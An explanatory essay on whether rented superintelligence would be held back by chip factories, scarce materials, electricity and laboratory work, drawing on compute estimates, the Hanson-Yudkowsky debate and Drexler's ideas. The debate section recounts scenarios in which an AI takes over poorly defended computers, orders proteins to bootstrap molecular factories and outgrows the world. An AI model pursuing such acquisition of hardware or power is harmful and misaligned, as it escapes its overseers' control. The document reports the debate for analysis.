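# Would superintelligence as a service be limited by chip factories, materials, energy and laboratories?

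## What the claim says, and what a rented AI runs on

Superintelligence as a service means AI that exceeds human experts at most cognitive work and runs on demand, in data centres, for whoever pays or has access. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, though writers define it differently. Some people expect such AI to transform the world within a few years of its arrival, because anyone who has the software can copy it almost for free. Others answer that it would still depend on chip factories, scarce materials, electricity and laboratory equipment, which can't be copied like software. This sceptical view has no founding paper or single name, and its arguments are spread across writing on semiconductors, power grids, economic growth and the design of AI, including Eric Drexler's description of advanced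 AI as a collection of services.

Suppose a customer with unlimited access to brilliant AI advice wants a new factory, or fab, for leading-edge chips, which require the most advanced manufacturing processes in use. The AI delivers a site plan, an equipment list, a construction schedule and a course for the technicians the same afternoon, but the machines arrive much later. An engineer who builds AI tools at a Samsung fab in the United States lays out the waiting times in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Building a fab takes two to four years. The machines for EUV lithography, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, take 12 to 18 months from order to use, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Once the fab is equipped, a silicon wafer, the disc on which chips are printed, can spend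 months passing through thousands of process steps. The staff must run wafers, find the defects, adjust the machines and run more wafers until enough of the chips work. This has historically taken leading-edge fabs one or two years.

AI would help with much of this. It could trace defects to their causes faster, plan the building work and train technicians, and the engineer expects it to remove almost every constraint on office work. Yet the engineer estimates that AI doing all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed, together with capable humanoid robots, would raise growth in the world's capacity for advanced chips only from 14% a year to about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years. The engineer calls this "ultimately a guess". The estimate is also low in large part because the period is so short that a fab begun today might not open within it.

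### Three different limits

People who say that hardware will hold AI back may mean any of these:

- Physical inputs limit how much AI anyone can run.
- Physical inputs limit how fast AI can improve.
- Physical inputs limit what AI can achieve in the world.

The story of the fab concerns only what gets achieved in the world. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace now, so that more of any other input adds little. AI was not the binding constraint in that story, because the customer had all the AI they could ask for. Conversely, AI might be so scarce that only a few laboratories can afford it, and still find them a drug that changes medicine.

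There is plenty of evidence in 2026 that hardware limits the running of AI. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to run trained models, known as inference capacity. An hour on an AI processor also costs about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

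The limit on improvement is harder to determine. Developers need chips to train new models and to test ideas for them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, about 27% from using better ones, and the rest from longer training runs. So roughly two thirds of that growth depended on what the chip industry delivered. Leading developers have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output, but they can't do so indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow little faster than the industry.

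An old essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, argued from the same dependence that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating fabs, because a few expensive fabs supply the computing power emulation would need. Any such argument is weakest on software, since better algorithms might improve AI on a fixed stock of chips. The runaway version of that process is called a software intelligence explosion. The Samsung engineer, though sceptical about fabs, does not rule out this kind of improvement.

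### The chain behind one request

A request to a rented AI goes to a data centre, a building full of servers with its own cooling, networks and power supply. Processors in one or more of those servers compute the answer, using hardware designed to do many calculations at once. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into a single module. The processor was made on a silicon wafer in a chip factory, or fab, most likely one belonging to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The fab uses hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, including ASML's EUV machines, and consumes silicon, gases, chemicals and metals, many of them extremely pure. The data centre also depends on power plants for its electricity. A single AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a running microwave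 oven.

Only a few companies carry out each step. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names three firms that make most high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), one that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips and one that makes the EUV machines. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest step. In late 2025 memory was perhaps the slowest, and the shortage also raised prices for phones, cars and games consoles, because the same companies supply their memory.

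Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that one chatbot query uses less electricity than a microwave does in ten seconds. But there are a great many queries, and all AI computing together draws tens of gigawatts.

The links also matter at different times. The data centre and the power plant have to be working when the request comes in, but the fab made the chips months or years before. A power cut stops the answers at once. A fire at a fab would leave every installed chip running and reduce later deliveries of new ones.

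### Stock and flow, speed limit and ceiling

That difference in timing is the difference between the stock of chips, all those now in service, and the flow, the new ones that arrive each year. The usual unit for both is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Real performance can differ from these theoretical peak rates.

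By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes time, so Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. The total sold had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. If production had then stayed at its 2025 rate, the total would still have tripled again in three years instead of one, reaching about 33 million by the end of 2026 and 60 million by the end of 2028, ignoring chips that wear out.

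Production is still growing. By Epoch AI's latest count, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

AI computing power can grow faster than the capacity of advanced fabs, which rises by only 14% a year, because each generation of chips does more work and AI chips can take a rising share of the wafers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from more chips. A 65% annual increase in chips is far above 14%, so it must draw on capacity that used to serve other products, and that source runs out once AI chips fill most of the advanced fabs.

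The number of chips can also understate how much work they can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

A supply shortage affects when something becomes possible but doesn't settle whether it ever will. Establishing a permanent ceiling would take different evidence, such as a physical law or a material that runs out and has no substitute. Much of the argument over hardware confuses the two. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt distinguish them in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*. They find that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will take cumulative AI computation past 10³⁶ operations by 2034, and that this lowers the odds of some near-term scenarios for transformative AI. They also think a large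 expansion of production is plausible.

Their limit of 10³⁶ operations is high, and it applies to a specific date. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would perform roughly 10³⁰ operations in a year if they ran continuously at full speed. If that total grew 2.5-fold each year for nine more years, it would still be about 200 times below the limit. The limit would therefore affect only scenarios that need far more computation than the present trend would supply.

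Limits on speed can matter a great deal to someone who expects the world to change within three years. They matter less over thirty years, and even less if AI-run industry could one day rebuild the whole supply chain.

### How many minds to a gigawatt

How much thinking does the hardware buy? A rough answer needs three numbers. A server with eight AI processors of the H100 generation delivers about 30 PFLOP/s at its peak, where one PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. It draws about 12 kilowatts. For the third number, take 1 PFLOP/s as the computing power that matches one human brain, a figure that comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, then gives:

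1,000,000 kW ÷ 12 kW per server ≈ 83,000 servers

83,000 servers × 30 minds per server ≈ 2.5 million minds

These minds run every hour of the year, while a person works about 2,000 of the 8,760, so 2.5 million minds would work as many hours as about 11 million full-time workers. A server and its share of the building, cooling and network cost about $425,000, or about $14,000 per mind.

The calculation makes no separate allowance for cooling and other overheads, although Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Comparison with a real site suggests that this omission makes little difference. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, and a capital cost of $35 billion. The example has 667,000 processors in one gigawatt for about the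 same money, so its 12 kilowatts per server seems to cover most of the overheads already. The 30 PFLOP/s figure is more optimistic. It relies on Nvidia's headline speed for the H100, which assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without the shortcut, the chip runs at about half that speed, which would cut the answer to around 1.3 million minds.

A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods, giving most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, a ten-thousandfold range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The researcher Tim Dettmers estimated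 10²¹, which would put a human-like mind out of reach for the century and comes close to claiming a ceiling. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to Dettmers, treats how much computation brain-like algorithms need as an open question.

| Operations per second for one mind | Minds per gigawatt | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 250 million | low end of Carlsmith's plausible range |
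| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 million | more likely than not enough, for Carlsmith |
| 10¹⁷ | 25,000 | high end of Carlsmith's plausible range |
| 10²¹ | 2 or 3 | Dettmers's estimate |

Even the middle row is open to doubt. Carlsmith warns that the experts he happened to reach may have leaned towards low figures. His number also depends on having the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory with fast enough access to it. AI systems are often limited by something other than arithmetic. When the AI 2027 forecast calculated how many research agents a given stock of chips could run, it counted memory bandwidth instead of operations. A mind that exceeds human experts may also need more hardware than one that equals them.

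Taken at face value, though, the middle row means that a large AI workforce would not require any new chip factories if the software existed. The 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would support 24 to 32 million always-on minds, even without Nvidia's shortcut. Together, those minds would work as many hours as more than 100 million people.

Every copy of an AI occupies hardware for as long as it runs. A spreadsheet program costs its maker almost nothing for each extra user, but each extra copy of an AI takes up a thirtieth of a server that somebody has to buy, house and power. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing what people see on social media. Each developer must also divide its own share between research,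 training and inference, so chips that are answering customers can't be used for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) sets out to estimate how developers divide their share.

Which of these considerations matters most depends on how much computation each mind needs, which varies by row in the table. If each needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the chips running at the end of 2025 would support only about 240,000 to 320,000 minds, and who could rent one would depend on how many chips the fabs produced. At 10¹³, the same chips would support about three billion minds, but a customer who wanted a fab would still have to wait for EUV machines.

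## 2008 to 2019: can intelligence alone change the physical world?

Writers were debating whether intelligence alone could change the physical world long before anyone could rent a capable AI. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave an early answer in *Thinkism*, a September 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He was criticizing the idea of the Singularity, a hypothetical time when self-improving AI sets off progress too fast for people to foresee. Kelly saw nothing in the universe or the human mind that would prevent a machine as smart as a person, and he thought a smarter one might well exist by 2045. But he wrote that "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

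Kelly quoted a scenario from the Singularity Institute in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design proteins, orders some from commercial laboratories and has the beginnings of a new kind of factory within days. He thought that people who believed this were confusing intelligence with work. He called their mistake "thinkism", the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it smartly enough.

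Ageing was one of Kelly's main examples. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments on living cells, and these take days, months or years to produce results. In physics, he argued, even people a thousand times smarter than today's physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without building a collider. He expected that good, fast simulations of cells would eventually exist, but researchers would still have to check them against real cells, which would take as long as the real processes do.

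More money, labour and machinery could build a collider sooner, but nothing can make a two-year study of ageing finish in one. An AI might still shorten the research by choosing better studies, or by running a thousand at once instead of one after another. Kelly hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly, but he never estimated by how much. His essay is therefore a good argument against a transformation within a week, but a much weaker one against a transformation within ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attempted an estimate of the speed-up in 2024 and gave his own list of limits on what intelligence can speed up.

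Kelly returned to the subject more than once. In an undated restatement, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he described AI as a commodity that people will soon buy in whatever quantity they want or can afford. He wrote that buyers would still need data, experience, imagination and perseverance. An AI that outdid human experts at most cognitive work would presumably already have imagination and perseverance, but it would not have the results of experiments that nobody has run.

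By 2017 Kelly was also disputing that such an AI was coming. Kelly (2017) said there was no evidence for the assumption that intelligence can expand without limit. In a list of counter-claims that Boing Boing (2017) reprinted, he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence has more than one dimension, and predicted that cost would constrain any emulation of human thought in another medium. These claims made his case easier to dismiss than in 2008, when he had accepted superintelligence for the sake of argument and argued that it would still have to wait for the physical world. The last of the 2017 counter-claims, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, repeats the 2008 argument and holds even if all the others are wrong.

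### The lone AI and its suppliers

About six weeks after Kelly's post, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to mean one AI in one place improving itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world, perhaps within days.

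Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and the hypertext links that the web later used. Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. Hanson thought that if any small group could have pulled far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it was this one. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

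Yudkowsky put more weight on suppliers. A team like Engelbart's writes software but buys chips from Intel and electricity from the power company. However good its software gets, the team can't improve the chips or lower the price of power while other firms make them, so its gains compound only in the work it does itself. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart would have gone foom even with his own chip factory, but argued that the more of the production process a group controls, the more each improvement can help produce the next.

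Hanson had already argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that rich economies have good reason to stay dependent on suppliers. He criticized futurists for expecting far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. A cell makes most of what it needs, and a small tribe once did too, but a modern town makes almost nothing it uses. Its people are rich because specialists elsewhere make everything better and more cheaply. Hanson applied this to chips. Designing smaller ones keeps getting harder, but the industry keeps up because a growing world economy can spend more on the problem each year, and a group that cut itself off would lose that support.

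By his figures, the world economy had doubled roughly every fifteen years over the past century, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming. He therefore thought it reasonable to imagine another jump in the growth rate. But he doubted that the jump would happen inside one company or one machine, because that would take a very powerful technology that advances without help from any other, and he had never seen one.

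When Hanson reposted parts of the essay in 2008, a reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the danger came less from isolated groups than from companies like Google, which use what the rest of the world produces but keep some of their own best tools to themselves. Such a company benefits from both trade and secrecy. That seems right for software, and it fairly describes an AI developer that uses its best model internally before selling access to it. But the developer still has to buy its chips from the same few firms as its rivals.

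Hanson also conceded that self-sufficiency is physically possible, but he claimed that it costs too much for people to choose it. An AI that valued independence for its own sake, or a government that feared a blockade, might accept the cost, but this wouldn't get either of them a leading-edge fab any sooner.

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson about the ordinary chip industry more than the rest of the debate suggests. He guessed that if a modern computer full of modern software were sent back to 1950, its owner could not use it to take over the world, even if the owner were the Soviet Union, because the computing industry "relies on a supply chain of chip factories". He also noted that a laboratory result that promises a 50% improvement in hardware makes little difference until somebody builds the factory to produce it. To change the world quickly, an AI would therefore have to manage without new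 conventional chip factories, and Yudkowsky suggested several ways it might.

One was to get more out of the computers that already exist. An AI might rent much more cloud computing or take over poorly defended machines. He wrote that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas human ancestors took about five million years to grow brains five times as large. He also suspected that existing computers were far more powerful than thinking requires, because people didn't yet know how to program them to think. He guessed, admittedly with "no real numbers behind it", that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of 2008, perhaps even one from 1996.

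Whether an AI has room for that kind of expansion depends on how much computing power it starts with. To grow five-thousandfold, a system that runs on one server with eight processors would need 40,000 processors, about 0.3% of the H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. A developer that already used a tenth of the world's AI computing power could grow at most tenfold, even by taking all of it. Yudkowsky was picturing an obscure project with modest hardware, unlike the leading developers of 2026. His guess about desktop computers remains open, because nobody has found the smallest machine that could run a human-level mind.

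He also thought that people don't make efficient use of the experimental data they already have. If the existing literature contains undiscovered answers, an AI can find them without waiting for a laboratory. Kelly said that the papers on ageing don't contain enough information, and he may well be right about ageing but wrong about other fields. Neither man offered a way to tell how many answers the existing literature still contains.

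Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree that computer hardware could limit the advantage of having the first emulations, which are copies of particular human brains running on computers. If people learn how to make emulations while computers are still too slow or expensive, Hanson reasoned, emulated workers will replace human ones gradually, as computers get cheaper. If they learn how only after suitable computers already cost far less than human wages, whoever has the know-how could suddenly become enormously rich. Yudkowsky likewise saw no special advantage in having the first emulations if they ran at a hundredth of human speed.

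The same reasoning applies to AI of any kind. Scarce chips slow its spread if the software is ready first, but chip supply hardly matters if there is already a huge stock of idle chips when the software is ready. 2026 looks more like the first case because the price of computing time is rising, though a large enough gain in efficiency could turn it into the second.

A writer on Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson in the debate and expected that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places. The writer was surprised that Hanson took the prospect seriously at all.

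### A factory that makes its own suppliers

Yudkowsky's most ambitious way to bypass the fabs was molecular manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. A molecular factory would build things by placing atoms according to a design. Drexler first described tiny factories that copied themselves much as bacteria do. According to Hanson's 1999 account, Drexler later favoured a general-purpose factory the size of a refrigerator, which would turn a few standard chemicals into almost any consumer product.

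Such a factory would do away with most of a supply chain. A chip fab needs many specialised machines because each does one kind of job, and every machine has its own suppliers. A molecular factory would build everything by placing atoms, so its owner could switch from making chips to making pumps by changing only the design. The raw materials would be common chemicals, and the factory could make solar cells for its own power. It could also make another factory, so its owner wouldn't have to wait a year for a machine from the Netherlands. If each factory took a day to copy itself, one could become about a billion in thirty days, as long as the raw materials held out.

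Yudkowsky said that a factory like this "swallows its own supply chain". He suggested that if one were sent back to 1950 with a library of designs, its owner really might take over the world. An answer in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) described gentler uses, including roads surfaced with solar cells and car factories that fit in a garage. The writer also expected that the technology would take hard work on a global scale to develop, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to one AI working alone.

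Yudkowsky proposed that an AI would get its first molecular factory by designing useful proteins, ordering them from laboratories that make proteins for paying customers, and using them as crude tools to make better tools. Yudkowsky (2008) also allowed for other methods, arguing in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that a sufficiently powerful intelligence might need only a short time to achieve molecular nanotechnology or some other quick way of building what it wanted.

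Hanson replied that taking over the world might require "more than a few mail-order proteins". Yudkowsky pointed to ribosomes, the parts of a living cell that make its proteins, as fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Biology proves that self-copying machinery can run on simple raw materials. But ribosomes make proteins, and making computer chips or steel requires machinery that no living thing contains.

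Hanson then remarked that the story assumed a great deal of intelligence, since a week-old machine would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Kelly's objection also applies here, because an AI could skip the experiments only if its first designs worked, or nearly worked, straight from theory. If the designs needed hundreds of rounds of testing, the AI would have to wait for every delivery like any other customer, and it would take years instead of days to reach its molecular factory. Who was right depends on how many rounds the AI would need, and there was no evidence on that in 2008.

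Yudkowsky himself raised several of the best doubts about molecular manufacturing. He admired Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, for its cautious assumptions, except the assumption that a broken part would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. Real faults are hidden, and finding them takes enormous effort, as programmers know. People control every bit in a computer, but making the bits do what anyone wants takes an international supply chain of millions of programmers. So a great deal of design work would remain even with perfect factories, though an AI that exceeded human experts would be well placed to do it.

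Yudkowsky also pointed out that self-copying comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip from somewhere else. The number of complete copies could then grow no faster than chips were delivered, however quickly the machine made its other parts.

Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, separated two claims that enthusiasts tended to combine, that atoms could be placed cheaply and that general-purpose plants would therefore replace most specialised ones. His 1999 essay had shown how much depends on going beyond the first. Manufacturing took about 15% of the economy's output, and the equipment for it only about 5%. Atomic precision by itself would make only the equipment cheaper. To make the rest cheap as well, a factory would have to run without people, handling quality control, waste and its own errors, and Hanson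 thought that this required AI far beyond anything available. That was a strong objection to nanotechnology arriving before AI, but it loses much of its force if superintelligence comes first, because such an AI would be good at running a factory without people.

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, stated that manufacturing with atomic precision doesn't exist and may not be feasible, though its effects could be dramatic if it is. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academic researchers paid it little explicit attention, though they were active in fields that might lead to it, such as building with DNA and moving atoms with fine probes. *For FAI*, a forum post by someone with some background in materials science, questioned whether people who worry about AI should lead with molecular nanotechnology and complained about "seeing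 all the physics swept under the rug".

Nothing known rules out molecular manufacturing, which weakens the claim that supply chains will limit AI permanently. But expecting it to bring change within a few years of superintelligence means relying on two unproven technologies. Some later forecasts of AI-run industry place nanotechnology late in that industry's growth, after robots and conventional factories.

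Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios needed molecular computers from the start. He estimated that a cubic metre of them, using a megawatt of electricity, would run a useful population of emulated researchers thinking ten thousand times faster than people. If each mind takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a megawatt of H100-generation servers would run about 2,500 minds at human speed, which is a quarter of the computation needed to run one mind ten thousand times faster. Emulations may well need more operations than that, in which case the servers would run even fewer minds. The speed in his scenarios therefore comes from the molecular computers as well as from the minds.

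Hanson saw no reason to assume that molecular factories would be local, even if they worked. In a remark that the Seasteading Institute reprinted in *Local production (not always)*, he said that people had generalised too far from the personal computer, and that computing itself was becoming less local. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from computers. He observed that a typical computer does its own hard calculations instead of passing them to specialised processors far away, even though sending data costs almost nothing. Later developments have favoured Hanson on this point. People who use a rented AI send the hard calculations to specialised processors in a distant data centre, because the hardware for a leading model does not fit under a desk.

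### The few factories behind cheap computing

While molecular factories remain hypothetical, computing power comes from fabs. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* uses that dependence to examine how brain emulation could be delayed. Branwen argued that emulation needs Moore's law to continue. Moore's law is the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which made computing steadily cheaper for decades. Continuing it, in Branwen's account, requires ever more advanced fabs that make cheap processors in huge numbers. Branwen extended the argument to other software, particularly AI, which a slowdown at the fabs would also delay.

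If a fab costs $7 billion and processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, the building and machines add about $2,300 to the cost of each wafer. At a tenth of the volume, they would add about $23,000. So cheap processors need a mass market, and each rise in the cost of a fab leaves fewer companies with enough customers to justify building one. Hanson's integrated economy therefore matters for AI, because for decades the buyers of ordinary computers and phones paid for the factories that AI would later need.

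The price of a chip factory, or fab, was rising fast in the 2010s. In The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Handel Jones, who ran the consultancy International Business Strategies, estimated that a state-of-the-art fab cost about $7 billion. He thought this could pass $16 billion by the 5nm generation of chips, perhaps in the early 2020s. Intel's revenue in 2015 was $55.4 billion, only 2% more than in 2011, so a $16 billion fab would cost nearly a third of its annual revenue. Linley Gwennap, an industry analyst, concluded that "from an economic standpoint, Moore's law is over".

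That verdict was premature for AI. TSMC makes the H100 with a process from the 5nm family, and the computing power of AI chips has kept growing far faster than Moore's law, partly because customers began to spend tens of billions of dollars on a single data centre. Gwennap was looking at an industry whose sales had stalled while its costs rose. AI brought in the missing sales, but it did not spread production among more companies, and the dependence on a few fabs that Branwen described is now greater than when he wrote.

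The weakest part of Branwen's argument is its premise that the software needs enormous computing power. Copying a brain in detail may take far more computation than reproducing what it can do, so an AI built in some other way might not need the extra hardware. If Yudkowsky was right about desktop computers, factories could already make the hardware for a human-level mind before the debate began. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain is wide enough that either man could be right. At the high end of that range, Branwen's conclusion holds even without brain emulation, because each mind would need dozens of processors, which only a handful of companies make.

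### Drexler's services

When Drexler (2018) returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, AI researchers had built many systems, some of which outperformed people at particular tasks. He argued that forecasters should learn from those systems instead of extrapolating from ideas about human thinking, as they had when AI was rudimentary. His report of the same title, published the following year, described superintelligent capability as a growing set of services. One might translate, another might design circuits, and together they could come to cover whatever a customer wanted done.

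Hanson had expected something similar in 1999, when he wrote that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation. That part of his forecast now looks wrong, since one large language model can converse, translate and write programs. The commercial part of the picture has proved more accurate, since customers do buy AI by the task or by the month from companies that own or rent the hardware.

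Thinking of AI as services makes it easier to see where hardware comes in, because each task has its own physical requirements. A service that translates a contract needs only a data centre. A service that designs a chip can also do its work in a data centre, but a customer who wants the chip itself must buy time in a fab. A service that tests a drug needs cells, equipment and weeks of waiting. An AI that is superhuman at all three would therefore transform translation long before it transformed medicine. Drexler's view of AI as services is compatible with his molecular factories, still the best-known proposal for avoiding fabs altogether, because molecular manufacturing would be another service if anyone could build the machines to provide it.

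The phrase "superintelligence as a service" appeared in a headline about Drexler's report, but it is rare. Sceptics have mostly used other terms, such as "thinkism", "autarky", "bottlenecks" and "compute".

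## 2010 to 2026: what happened when specialised materials ran short

Drexler's molecular factory would have run on a few common chemicals, but a real fab needs more unusual materials. It uses helium to cool wafers and neon in some of its lasers, and the silicon for its wafers is melted in crucibles of extremely pure quartz. For several of these materials, one country or even one small town supplies most of what the industry needs. People who think that materials will hold AI back can cite a long series of shortages. Their opponents can reply that the chip industry survived them and that shortages tend to resolve themselves, an argument much older than the debate about AI.

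### A wager on five metals

In the 1970s the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that a growing population would make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought high prices would come back down, because people would use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, which sympathises with Simon, he expected these responses to leave prices lower than before the shortage began. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

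The basket cost less, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. That payment implies that the basket's real price had fallen by about 58%, although HumanProgress puts the fall at 36%. According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a posthumous tribute by a friend, Ehrlich later admitted that he hadn't known enough economics to appreciate how markets lower commodity prices. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider had offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends such as carbon dioxide levels and air pollution in Asia. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare.

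Simon's win depended heavily on the decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 in *Luck or Skill?* (2009). Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of these 98 bets, and 59% of bets lasting 25 years. The 1980s were among the 15 worst decades for him. *Better lucky than good* (2022) likewise concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not with a carefully chosen basket.

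HumanProgress replied by pricing the metals in hours of work instead of dollars. On that measure Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year bets up to 2019. But a price in hours falls whenever wages rise faster than the price of the metal, so a fall shows that workers could afford more tungsten, not that tungsten became easier to produce. Lawn (2010) made a more basic objection in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, arguing that prices reflect the relative scarcity of resources, not their absolute scarcity.

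Over ten years, then, neither man had a reliable bet. Even a clear win for Simon would not show that his argument applies to chips. His argument requires a producer who can respond when the price rises. Copper and nickel have huge markets, and companies open mines to supply them, but for some of the materials in a chip there may be no such producer.

### Metals that nobody mines for their own sake

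Gallium makes up about 50 parts per million of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refiners extract it while they process the bauxite. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, estimated world output in 2025 at about 900 tonnes, which would be worth about $520 million at the average price of American imports. That is tiny beside the aluminium industry, so nobody will mine much more bauxite just for its gallium. Germanium is also a by-product, mostly of zinc ores and coal, and most helium is a by-product of natural gas. If a gas plant shuts, it stops producing helium too, even if the price of helium is high.

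Nassar, Graedel and Harper found that 38 of the 62 metals and similar elements they examined came mostly as by-products of mining something else (*By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply*, 2015). They argued that the supply of such metals responds little to price, because it depends on how much of the main metal companies produce. Simon's other cures, recycling and substitution, also work poorly here. For 27 of the 38, manufacturers recycle less than 1% of the metal from discarded products, and the likeliest substitutes are often chemically similar elements that are by-products too.

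The amount of gallium in the ores that refineries process sets a ceiling on supply, but most refineries don't extract it. In *On the current and future availability of gallium*, Frenzel, Ketris and colleagues (2016) calculated that the bauxite and zinc ores already being processed could yield at least five times as much gallium as the industry was then producing. They found that output was limited by "installed production capacity", meaning the equipment to extract gallium. They expected no persistent shortage, but allowed for short ones with causes other than geology.

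Nassar and colleagues were right that a ceiling exists, but Frenzel and colleagues showed that gallium production was far below it. HZDR's press release on Frenzel's research, *Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher* (2016), estimated that producers could obtain 2,900 to 10,400 tonnes of gallium a year, compared with 440 tonnes in 2014, and 1,200 to 4,300 tonnes of germanium, compared with 165. Gallium output has since doubled, which fits Frenzel's account, but nearly all of the new supply is Chinese. In 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium, the unrefined metal that comes straight from ore.

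Chipmakers need extremely pure materials, so a new mine does little for a fab unless someone nearby can refine its output. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) estimated that in 2024 the world had the capacity to extract about 1,100 tonnes of primary gallium a year, but to refine only about 340 tonnes to high purity. Similarly, every steelworks that separates oxygen from air could collect some neon, but before 2022 a couple of Ukrainian companies purified much of the neon used in chipmaking.

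### Exports that a government can stop

When one country produces most of a material, its government can use the supply to put pressure on buyers. In September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stalled for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders, and at the time China mined well over 90% of the world's supply. Prices rose several-fold by the middle of 2011 and then fell back. Japan helped to finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and Japanese manufacturers learned to use less of the metals.

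By 2025 China's share of rare-earth output had fallen to about 69%, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025), but it still had about 85% of processing capacity. In fifteen years, helped by high early prices and government money, other countries had made much more progress in mining than in refining.

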